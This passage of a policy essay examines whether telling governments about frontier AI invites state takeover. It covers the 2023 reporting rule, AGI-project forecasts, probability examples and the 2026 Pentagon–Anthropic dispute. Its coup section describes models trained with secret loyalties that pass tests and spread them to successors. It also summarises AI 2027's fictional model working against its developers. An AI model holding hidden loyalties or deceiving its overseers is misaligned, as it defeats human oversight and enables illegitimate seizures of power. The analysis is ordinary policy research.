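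The prohibition also restricts only the disclosure of information, not its use. OpenAI seems to have noticed this gap. According to Bullock, it asked BIS in its comment to use the information only to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". OpenAI was trying to limit what the government could do with a report, but the phrase comes from the order itself and includes the word "availability". An official who wanted a model for the military could argue that securing its availability was the permitted purpose.

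Other critics thought the Act was the wrong statute. Bullock cites the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, which argued that the government shouldn't use an emergency law in peacetime for purposes with no direct link to defence production. The Mercatus Center also pointed out that the order relied on a Cold War-era law.

Bullock found the legal version of this objection weak. Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, energy production and critical infrastructure protection. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. He also noted that none of the leading AI companies had objected to mandatory reporting as such, and a lawsuit would probably have to come from one of them. He is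 probably right about the law, but the same broad definition applies to the rest of the Act, so the reading that makes the reporting rule lawful also gives the government more room to use the Act's stronger powers.

### Revocation, and what the reports led to

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 cancelled actions and gives no reason specific to AI. BIS had not yet issued a final rule. ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next* reports that a general freeze on new regulations paused the draft, and that some Republicans in Congress had attacked the use of the Defense Production Act. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* and Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) both say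 the requirement to share safety test results stopped immediately. Section 705 remained law because an executive order can't repeal a statute.

There is no public evidence that any report under Executive Order 14110 led to state control of a company or a model. We can infer very little from this about what governments do with such reports, because BIS ran only one survey, the answers are confidential, and hardly any model was large enough to require a report.

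The revocation is slightly better evidence. A government using the reports to choose what to take would have had a reason to keep receiving them, but this one gave them up. Its lack of interest didn't last, however. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, resemble those in the order he revoked.

### Forecasts of a government project

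While Commerce was working on its rule, other people were predicting or recommending far more state involvement than a quarterly email.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay series called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AI to progress so fast that the US government would have some form of AGI project, similar to the Manhattan Project, by 2027 or 2028. His main reason was that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would decide the military balance between countries. He also didn't believe start-ups could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and he didn't want a company's chief executive to command it. Companies might join the project more or less voluntarily, through defence contracts or a joint venture, and end up working for the national security state without formal nationalization.

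In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI, motivated by competition with China. It wanted multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for AI supplies under the priority system that the Defense Production Act supports. These measures would have stopped short of seizing the companies.

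The "soft nationalization" analysis of 2024 was partly a response to Aschenbrenner. Like him, it predicted that national security concerns would lead the US government to take increasing control, but it judged a single consolidated project unlikely. Frontier AI had already attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and involved tens of thousands of people. Several of the companies were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business, so removing one would damage the whole company. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. And a government that mainly cares about security could get what it wants more easily by other means, such as placing staff inside a company, taking a board seat or approving its customers.

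These obstacles may matter only while officials regard AI as an ordinary industry. If they came to believe that one system could decide a war, they might well find the money and the legal authority, so a single project shouldn't be ruled out. But that belief wouldn't give them a reason to prefer ownership if contracts and orders already gave them control over the uses they care about. The forecasts are closer than they look, since Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" project could result from the gradual steps that the soft nationalization analysis describes.

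None of these predictions and proposals depended on confidential reports. The commission argued from rivalry with China, which everyone could see, and Aschenbrenner expected AI to become too capable for Washington to ignore. If they were right, a reporting rule might change when the state steps in, but it would hardly be the reason the state does so. The soft nationalization analysis did include reporting, as one of the mildest of many ways a government could extend its control over AI development.

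### The argument in four premises

The argument that early notice invites a takeover needs four premises:

1. Notice tells the state something that it wouldn't otherwise learn in time.
2. The news raises the state's wish for control more than its wish for restraint.
3. The state has the power to act on that wish.
4. The result is worse than leaving the company in control.

Supporters of reporting also state the first premise, because it is their reason for wanting reports. BIS said the government needed to know who was developing these models and what the models were like. Bullock argues that voluntary commitments let companies share "whatever information they want to share, whenever they want to share it". Anyone who accepts this premise can't also dismiss the takeover argument by saying the state would have found out anyway.

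The soft nationalization analysis comes closest to stating the second claim. It predicted that the US government wouldn't slow frontier AI development without an international agreement that included China, and that it would respond to growing security concerns by increasing its control. Aschenbrenner also expected alarm in Washington to lead to a government AI project rather than a pause in development. But both discussed the state's general reaction to powerful AI. The claim that a company's report would increase government control, and would do so more than it increased restraint, is a reconstruction.

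The BIS proposal shows how hard this premise is to check, because officials wanted the same test results both to supply the military and to guard against misuse. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* describes another use, giving the government advance notice of work that it may want to stop companies from exporting to China. Such a ban restrains the company, but it also gives the state a say over who may have the model.

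Much published work supports the third premise. Bullock shows how widely presidents have used the Defense Production Act, and the commission's proposal relied on that Act's priority system. The soft nationalization analysis lists thirteen sets of policy levers, from monitoring to a ban on development. It disputes only the strongest version of the premise, that the state can take over the whole industry.

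The fourth premise had the least support in this period, and Aschenbrenner rejected it. He thought a government project would be dangerous, but less so than leaving superintelligence to private companies. The closest defence of the premise came from people who distrusted emergency powers. President George H. W. Bush, whom Bullock quotes, said in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation made a similar complaint about the AI rule. Both objected to government overreach in general, and neither compared a state that controls a very powerful AI system with a company that does. The soft nationalization analysis mentioned the danger of AI power becoming concentrated in the military-industrial complex, but only as a question for later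 research.

The chain as a whole is also a reconstruction, because the people who supplied its parts didn't offer them as reasons against telling the government. Aschenbrenner thought Washington was paying too little attention to AI.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic with invented numbers helps show which premises matter most. "Takeover" means compelled assistance or any stronger government intervention, and "restraint" means officials get the developer to delay a model or add safeguards.

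Suppose that, without a notification duty, the state would find out about a dangerous model 70% of the time. Suppose also that the chance of a takeover is 20% if the state knows about the model and 5% if it doesn't. The duty would inform the state in the other 30% of cases, so it would raise the chance of a takeover by 0.30 × (20 − 5) = 4.5 percentage points, from 15.5% to 20%.

Suppose knowing also raises the chance of restraint from 10% to 40%. The duty then raises the total chance of restraint by 0.30 × (40 − 10) = 9 percentage points, from 31% to 40%.

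With these numbers the second premise is false, because notice increases restraint twice as much as it increases takeovers. The argument could still hold if a takeover would do more than twice as much harm as restraint does good, because the duty would then do more harm than good overall. The argument therefore needs a weaker second premise and a stronger fourth one. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the duty because one is much more afraid of the state.

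The state has other ways to learn about a model. Employees talk to journalists, government customers see early versions under contract, and companies release their products to the public. Each of these makes it less likely that the state would have stayed ignorant, and so reduces what notice adds:

| Chance that the state would have stayed ignorant | Takeover risk that notice adds | Restraint that notice adds |
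|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5 points | 9 points |
| 10% | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| 2% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

The ratio between the last two columns never changes. The first premise therefore determines how much is at stake, but not which side is right. If the state nearly always finds out anyway, notification can do little of the harm critics fear or the good supporters expect.

The table is too simple because it treats all ways of finding out as equally useful for takeover and restraint. Officials who learn of a model from its public release are too late to delay the release, but they can still take control of the model. Suppose that releases cut the chance that officials would not know in time without notice to 10% for takeovers, but leave it at 30% for restraint. Notice then adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk of takeover and 9 points, six times as much, to the chance of restraint.

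Contracts may shift the balance the same way, since the agencies that buy a model are the ones that want to use it. If the NSA was already using Mythos, for example, it would learn little from a mandatory report on the model, but officials who work on defence against hackers might learn a good deal.

### What a surprised state might do

The example also assumes that if the developer tells the state nothing, the state will never find out. But it may find out late, and from something much worse than a report, such as a major attack using the model. The Cairo Review similarly warns that late discovery could push Washington towards heavier control.

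Suppose that in half of the same 30% of cases, the state eventually gets such a shock. Suppose also that a shocked state takes over 50% of the time, while one that never finds out still does so 5% of the time. Without the duty, these cases contribute 0.15 × 50 + 0.15 × 5 = 8.25 points of takeover risk. With the duty, the state knows early in all of them, and they contribute 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. Notice now lowers the chance of a takeover from 22.25% to 20%.

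Whether early notice lowers the risk of a takeover depends on how common these shocks are and how often they lead a state to take over. If shocks occur in half of the cases where the state would otherwise be unaware, notice lowers the risk as long as a shocked state takes over more than 35% of the time. If they occur in only a quarter of those cases, a shocked state has to take over more than 65% of the time, which is a high rate even for a frightened government.

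There is little evidence about the real figures. The wartime release of census records gives some indication, but a war is a different kind of shock from an unexpected AI system. The reply also depends on the assumption that a report prevents surprise. Bullock points out that an agency needs experience to work out what to ask and what the answers mean. If nobody at BIS could tell from a red-team report that a model was dangerous, the attack would be just as much of a shock, and the government would already have a record of who held the weights.

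## 2025: Whether a government AI project would concentrate power more than companies do

The argument that notice invites a takeover depends on its last premise, that a takeover would be worse than leaving the company in control. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, made a more direct case for that premise in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper examines what would change if all Western AGI development moved into a single project. Forethought calls it a rough research note and says it is very unclear whether such a merger would be good or bad, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

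The number of AI projects is separate from who controls them. One company could drive out its rivals and stay private, and a government could control five companies through contracts and release conditions. A government AGI project usually means both a single project and state control.

### What a merger takes away

Suppose three companies each have a model like the hacking one in the earlier example. Each wants to sell access, partly because customers could otherwise go to the other two, so banks and hospitals get a good version to defend themselves with. Each company also employs people who could recognise the signs if a competitor misused its model and would have a commercial reason to say so.

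If the three companies merge, the new project has more chips and researchers than any of them had, so it can probably build a stronger model. It doesn't have to sell that model to anyone, so outsiders may lose access to it. The people who could best have judged the project from outside now work for it. Forethought expects the loss of access to matter a great deal because it has in mind future systems that would give their users far more power than a chatbot does.

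The merged project would also be closer to the government. The president and senior officials have limited time, so they could supervise one project much more closely than five. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the project and the government would each become less independent of the other.

Secrecy would probably increase too. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses the Manhattan Project to show how secretive a government project can become. Officials put much of the money into a trust account hidden from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress. There was no public debate about building, testing or using the bomb. Britain and Canada handed over research and some of their scientists, but had no part in the decisions and no access to the bomb after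 the war.

Belfield also writes that high-security work would subject AI researchers to intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. He is mainly worried about recruitment, but these conditions would also make misconduct harder to expose. An engineer who leaked classified information would risk prison, not just the lawsuit and lost job that can follow from leaking a company's secrets.

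A well-designed project could keep some of the checks on power that the merger removes. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or bar the project from political lobbying and from investing in media companies. Forethought replies that a government can reverse such policies, whereas a company that stops selling to its customers may go out of business.

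How much a merger concentrates power depends on what would have happened without it. If one company were about to leave the others far behind, merging them would remove little competition. Forethought doesn't think such a lead is inevitable, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project could still be profitable even if the two split the revenue equally.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

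Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders and civil servants have to keep the government running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their jobs removes the need to persuade them.

As an invented example, suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 50 do so is only about 0.5%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 59%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so both figures are too low, but a smaller group is still much easier to assemble.

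The paper describes three ways this could happen.

**Open loyalty.** A head of state has AI systems built for the armed forces and the civil service, designed to obey whoever is at the top. The systems gradually replace people, and each replacement looks reasonable because it saves money or helps the country keep up with a foreign rival. When the leader eventually gives an illegal order, the systems carry it out.

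**Secret loyalty.** People who control a model's training, such as a chief executive or a few senior engineers, train it to serve their interests while behaving normally in tests. The model then helps build its successors and passes the loyalty to them. The government buys these systems and puts them into sensitive positions without knowing whom they serve.

A small group with exclusive access to the best model could use it to plan, hack, persuade people or design weapons. If the model also speeds up AI research, the group's lead may grow quickly, and outsiders may not know what the group can do.

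The danger of open loyalty comes mostly from heads of state, who can lawfully decide what the armed forces use, while the danger of secret loyalty comes mostly from company insiders. Either could exploit exclusive access. The paper therefore sees risks in both governments and companies, although a single government project makes two of the three routes easier. Forethought argues that such a project could keep its best systems to itself because no Western competitor would have anything similar. It could also hide a secret loyalty more easily, since fewer independent experts could find it.

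This argument is about what future AI would make possible, and no coup of this kind has taken place. Open loyalty needs systems that can replace soldiers and officials in large numbers, which is far beyond what a model that finds software flaws can do. Exclusive access needs the least new technology. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos was already a mild version of it, though the company shared the model with outside firms and wasn't trying to gain power over anyone.

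### The case for state control

The simplest counterargument is that a president answers to voters, courts and a legislature, while the head of a company may answer to almost no one. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. OpenAI's board was supposed to check its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did dismiss him in November 2023, but the staff overruled it. Most of them threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

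Belfield thinks companies would face serious legitimacy problems if they began making decisions that affected all of humanity. He also doubts that they could protect their models. As of 2024, he says, no company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, which is roughly the level needed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a foreign state would take the fourth or fifth. Theft also matters for concentration of power, because a thief would not be accountable to the people who hold the developer accountable.

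A single project could also slow down more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that a project without domestic rivals could adopt one set of danger thresholds and stop when it reached them, without worrying that a less careful company would carry on. Anthropic's safety policy, in the October 2024 version she cites, let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Another argument is that if each attempt to build AGI carries some chance of producing a system nobody can control, fewer attempts would lower the overall risk.

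Forethought accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but thinks the benefit may be small. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and regulation could restrain the race between companies without ending competition. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research partly to look responsible.

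The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause when the work became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had set up the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop when it was close to winning.

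People's views on this depend heavily on whether they think disaster is more likely to come from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers) or from concentrated power. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could accept everything Forethought says about concentrated power and still prefer a single project, if they thought that project would slow down.

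The argument from accountability also has a weakness, because officials have to carry out a court's ruling against a president, and an election removes a leader only if the people who run the government accept the result. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how AI could replace these people. Democratic checks may therefore work well against a government that uses AI much as it uses other software, but much less well against one that has handed most of its work to AI.

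Belfield compares a private project, a national project and a US-led project with allied countries on seven tests, and ranks the three on each (1 is best):

| Test | Private | National | US-led with allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe against accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
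| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. If all seven tests count equally, private and national projects tie, with ranks totalling 16 each. A national project ranks last on misuse, which for Belfield includes using AI to concentrate power or erode democracy, but ahead of companies on legitimacy, security and safety. Someone who accepts every ranking could therefore prefer either one, depending on whether they worry more about theft and accidents or about their own government misusing AI.

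### How rivals abroad might respond

A government project might also provoke other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns against a Manhattan Project-style race for superintelligence. A rival that expects such a project to succeed has a strong reason to stop it, for example through cyberattacks. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back from seeking dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. The paper says it is describing a form of deterrence and isn't calling for attacks.

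Belfield reaches a similar view by listing a rival's options. A country that can't win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or try coercion through sanctions, espionage, a blockade or even military strikes. Hastings-Woodhouse wants detailed plans in case an adversary threatens nuclear war.

A foreign threat also affects power at home. Governments relax legal limits on themselves in emergencies, as Congress did with census records in 1942. A project that provokes threats from abroad would give its leaders a good, and possibly correct, argument for more secrecy and less outside oversight.

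It is less clear that public ownership would be the cause. A rival would fear a superintelligent system that the United States could use against it, whoever owned the system. To the Chinese government, a private company with close ties to the Pentagon might look much the same as a national project. But a national project adds a visible decision by the state to pursue the technology, which makes the effort harder to present as ordinary business.

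### From a briefing to state control in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that shows how these pressures might combine. Its leading company, OpenBrain, briefs US officials early in 2027 on a powerful new model called Agent-2. No law requires the briefing, but the company wants to stay on good terms with the only body that could stop it and expects officials to find out anyway.

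The officials are most interested in the model's hacking ability. Someone suggests nationalization, but the president's advisers persuade him that it would damage a successful industry. The government settles for stricter security conditions in OpenBrain's defence contract.

Then Chinese spies steal the model. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Later in the year, as OpenBrain's systems take over more of its research, officials draw up plans to use the Defense Production Act on the trailing companies' computing power. The government makes its largest change after a whistleblower tells the press that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its developers. It sets up a joint committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain.

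The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 and humanity eventually loses control to AI. In the other, the committee slows down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the trailing companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Control stays with humans, but only a very small number of them. Some members of the committee realise that whoever the AI obeys could rule the world.

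A story can't show how often any of this would happen, but it is useful for its order of events, which its authors thought plausible. The briefing alone leads only to some contract conditions. The theft and the leak, which both shock the government, lead to much more. This fits the earlier warning about a surprised state better than the claim that early notice leads to a takeover. But the briefing does put nationalization on the president's list of options, and by the time of the leak, officials already have a contract and staff inside the company to build on.

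The slower ending also shows why the choice between one project and several is difficult. In that ending, consolidation gives the committee enough of a lead to make its AI safe, but it also removes the competitors that could have checked the committee.

### One misuse under three kinds of control

Companies and governments are easier to compare on a particular abuse than on power in general. Suppose someone wants to use the hacking model to read an opposition party's email before an election. The table compares this plan under private control, a single government project, and mixed control, where a company owns the model and the state uses it.

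| Question | Several private companies | One government project | Company owns, state uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people must agree? | An executive and a few engineers | A leader and a chain of officials, which gets shorter as AI replaces them | People on both sides if the model stays on the company's servers; officials alone if the state has the weights |
| Who can refuse? | The engineers | The officials, at the risk of their careers | The officials, and the company unless the law compels it |
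| Who can find out? | Rival companies, security firms, regulators, reporters | Inspectors general, cleared members of Congress, leakers | All of these, if the company can see what the state does and may talk about it |
| Who can reverse it? | Courts and police, who don't work for the company | Courts, Congress and voters, but the executive enforces the law | The company can cut off access; the other checks depend on who is at fault |

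Private control does worst on the first question. An executive with a loyal engineer or two may be able to run the model without anyone else knowing, whereas an intelligence agency normally has lawyers, managers and written procedures. Agencies have abused their powers despite these, but the procedures mean an abuse usually involves more people.

Private control does better on the last question. If a company breaks into the party's email, the police can arrest the people responsible and a court can shut the system down. If the president orders the break-in, the people who would make the arrests work for the president. Congress and the courts could still act, but more slowly, and they might have to fight over classified evidence first.

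This advantage disappears if a company becomes strong enough to resist the state. A company whose AI could disable police networks, or that had secretly made the army's own systems loyal to it, would have little to fear from a court order. Nobody could then overrule either the company or a government project, though the elected government would at least have started with some public consent.

Mixed control is the hardest to judge because small details, such as who holds the weights, change how concentrated power becomes. If the company depends on defence contracts and is not allowed to discuss them, the arrangement can combine a company's short chain of command with a government's secrecy. Soft nationalization carries this risk because the company may look independent long after it has lost the ability to refuse government demands.

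### What notice changes

Early notice to the government reduces the risk of abuse under private control. If a company has to report that its model can break into well-defended networks, officials know what to look for when the party's email leaks, and which company to ask. This makes it harder for an executive to use the model secretly, and more likely that the police could stop the abuse, because the government has had a chance to prepare.

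Notice alone changes very little in the table's entries for government misuse. A president who has read a report on the hacking model still can't use it to read anyone's email. The same number of officials must agree, and the company can still refuse.

The answers begin to change with testing access, because it lets some officials run the model themselves. During a review before release, they may be among the very few people outside the company who can, which is a temporary form of exclusive access. The company can no longer refuse to help once the government can compel it to, and it can no longer cut the government off once the government has a copy of the weights. A single project also removes the rivals that might notice something wrong.

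There are two exceptions. First, some reports are useful in themselves, as the Chinese rules on software flaws showed. If a developer reports an unpatched flaw that its model found, an agency could exploit the flaw to read the email without access to the model. Second, a report can shift power within the government. If only the president's staff see it, the president can prepare for a new capability before Congress knows it exists. Representative Moran's bill would reduce the second problem because congressional leaders would also hear about the most serious incidents.

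So the case against notice depends mostly on the claim that it makes the later steps more likely. The papers on concentrated power give strong reasons to worry about those steps, but they don't show that giving notice leads to them.

### Informing a government without empowering one leader

Several of these authors propose ways to divide the power a government would gain. Hastings-Woodhouse has the most detailed design, although she takes no position on whether a government project should exist and leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her report. Her main concern is accidents, but many of her measures would also affect a leader who wanted to abuse the project.

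She would send reports of dangerous capabilities to the project's board, named people in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risk. Urgent reports could use a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to warn the president of emergencies. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. With several recipients, a leader can't easily hide a report or pretend it never arrived. However, she suggests the NSA as a possible operator, and in the version of CRITIC she describes, only the NSA could transmit a message. If the NSA wanted a new hacking capability for itself, it would control the delivery of reports about that capability, so the design would need a second route.

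Congress would give the board the legal power to approve or block the training of larger models and some of their uses within the project. The board would include civilian technical experts, and the riskiest decisions would need a supermajority. She bases it partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Senate must confirm that board's five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

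The board would probably work better against accidents than against abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to judge technical safety and stay out of decisions about how to use AI strategically. She has a sensible reason, since a board that decided everything would itself concentrate power. Under her design, the board could halt the deployment of a model it judged unsafe. But a president who wanted to use a technically safe model against the opposition could call that a strategic decision, and the board would have no clear authority to stop it.

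Presidents can also remove people who are supposed to check them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls perhaps the closest analogy for her board's binding powers. She also suggests a special inspector general for the project. Neither that official nor the board would offer much protection if the president could replace them during a dispute.

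Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose building some of the limits into the AI itself. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, and government systems would follow the law over any one person's orders. Outside experts would check models for secret loyalties, and armed forces would buy from more than one developer so that a single hidden loyalty couldn't compromise all their systems. A model that refuses illegal orders would restore part of the check that is lost when AI replaces soldiers who might have refused. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, so this works only if outsiders can inspect the model actually in use. The leader of a secret government project may deny them that access before anything else.

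Forethought prefers to spread AI capabilities among several companies. A central project might do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. If a private developer took the lead, the government could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Spreading capabilities would mean that outside experts still understood the technology and had models to defend themselves with.

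Sharing would also spread dangerous capabilities. If five companies receive a slightly weaker version of the hacking model, thieves have five places to steal it from. Forethought answers that the government could provide or require strong security at each company. That may be feasible, but it would involve officials more deeply in all five.

Belfield's solution is for the United States to run a public-private partnership with allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies would contribute money, researchers and access to the chip supply chain. They couldn't outvote Washington, but Washington would have to consult them, and they could leave if they objected. A plan for a surprise attack, for example, would be harder to keep secret if it needed the cooperation of several governments.

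An ally's threat to leave is probably strongest at the beginning. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes essential chip-making machines, and Taiwan is home to TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, so the project would struggle without them. But Belfield places the computing clusters in the United States and puts the US national security community in charge of securing them. An ally that left after training finished could withhold future chips but couldn't take back the model. It would be in a better position under another of his options, which would send copies of the weights to licensed organisations in each country. He also expects a successful partnership to absorb the remaining private and national projects, which would remove the outside rivals that Forethought wants to keep.

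Another of Belfield's ideas would give each partner an actual veto. Chips could require cryptographic approval from every partner before starting a large training run, so no government could start one alone. The technology needs more research, and the veto he describes covers only training. To stop a leader from misusing a finished model, the partners would need a similar lock on the chips that run it, and they would have to agree on which uses to allow.

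Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also discusses a project shared between governments. One note in the series, which Forethought presents as unfinished work, includes a draft treaty in plain English and tentatively concludes that an international project is feasible and desirable. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2024 paper's conclusion, from comparing one Western project with several, that the quality of the design mattered more than the number of projects. But a treaty would take years to negotiate, and a government that had just learned of a useful capability might not wait.

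## February to April 2026: The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic's cooperation

In February 2026, the US Secretary of Defense threatened to force Anthropic to supply its AI model Claude without the limits the company had set on military use. The dispute is a good test of the argument that telling governments early invites a takeover, because court records show in some detail what officials knew about Claude and how they had learned it.

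### How the dispute unfolded

Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out what neither side disputes. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that choose and attack targets on their own).

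These limits were only contract terms. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't see what users asked it, change it or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

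Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception. A commander would understandably not want to depend on getting that permission.

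Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the Pentagon needed Claude, which conflicted with calling its maker a supply chain risk.

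Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

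The government never issued an order under the Defense Production Act. Lawfare reported that the government had apparently dropped that threat in favour of the designation. So the Pentagon tried to gain control over how it used Claude, failed, and then tried to expel Anthropic.

### What the Defense Production Act can require

The 2023 reporting rule relied on the Act's power to gather information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which can compel a company to supply things. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that some Title I powers are much stronger than others.

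The most common is the priority order, which requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, for example, it would have to process the Pentagon's requests first. The government regularly uses priority orders, including for software, and their legality isn't in much doubt. But the Pentagon already had access to Claude, so getting priority wouldn't have resolved the dispute.

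Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let it be used. The government might have demanded at least four things from Anthropic.

The most likely demand was for **changed terms of use**. The government could argue that Claude without the two restrictions is the same product on different terms, and that the power to set conditions covers terms. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of what it sells, so the government would be demanding a product Anthropic offers to nobody. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its established terms, but the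 Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government the stronger argument, though neither side has an easy case.

**Removed safeguards.** The commercial version of Claude comes with separate software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests. The government could say that switching this off, like changing the contract terms, leaves the model itself unchanged. Anthropic's best objection would again be that it doesn't sell an unprotected version. That objection would be weak in the military's case, because Anthropic already supplied a government version whose monitoring software couldn't block anything.

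**Retraining.** Some of Claude's refusals come from its training, and removing them would require training a new model. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly say the president can order one. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to grant such a large power clearly before the executive can claim it. Anthropic could also argue that training choices are a form of expression, so an order to change them would compel speech. The courts haven't settled that question.

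Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture. This probably overstates the threat. In Judge Lin's account, the threat was to make Anthropic provide its services without the disputed restrictions, which were in the contract.

An order to hand over a model's weights would come closest to outright appropriation. The government could call the weights a "material" and allocate them to itself. Anthropic could reply that it sells the use of its models, not the right to copy and alter them. It could also claim compensation, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. But compensation wouldn't necessarily stop the transfer, and it wouldn't restore the company's ability to refuse. Anthropic had already largely lost that ability for models on the Pentagon's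 systems, so an order would matter most for a new model that only Anthropic could run.

Compelling a company to do research is also harder than compelling it to deliver steel. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has a few years of technical experience at a frontier AI company, describes a hypothetical attempt. The government first wins unrestricted use of an existing model, which falls behind its competitors within about three months. It then gets the newest model and finds that refusals are trained into the weights. When it forces the company to retrain the model, the work takes twice as long as usual and several important researchers leave. The scenario assumes that researchers would mostly side with their employer, but it gives a practical reason why a government might settle for changed terms.

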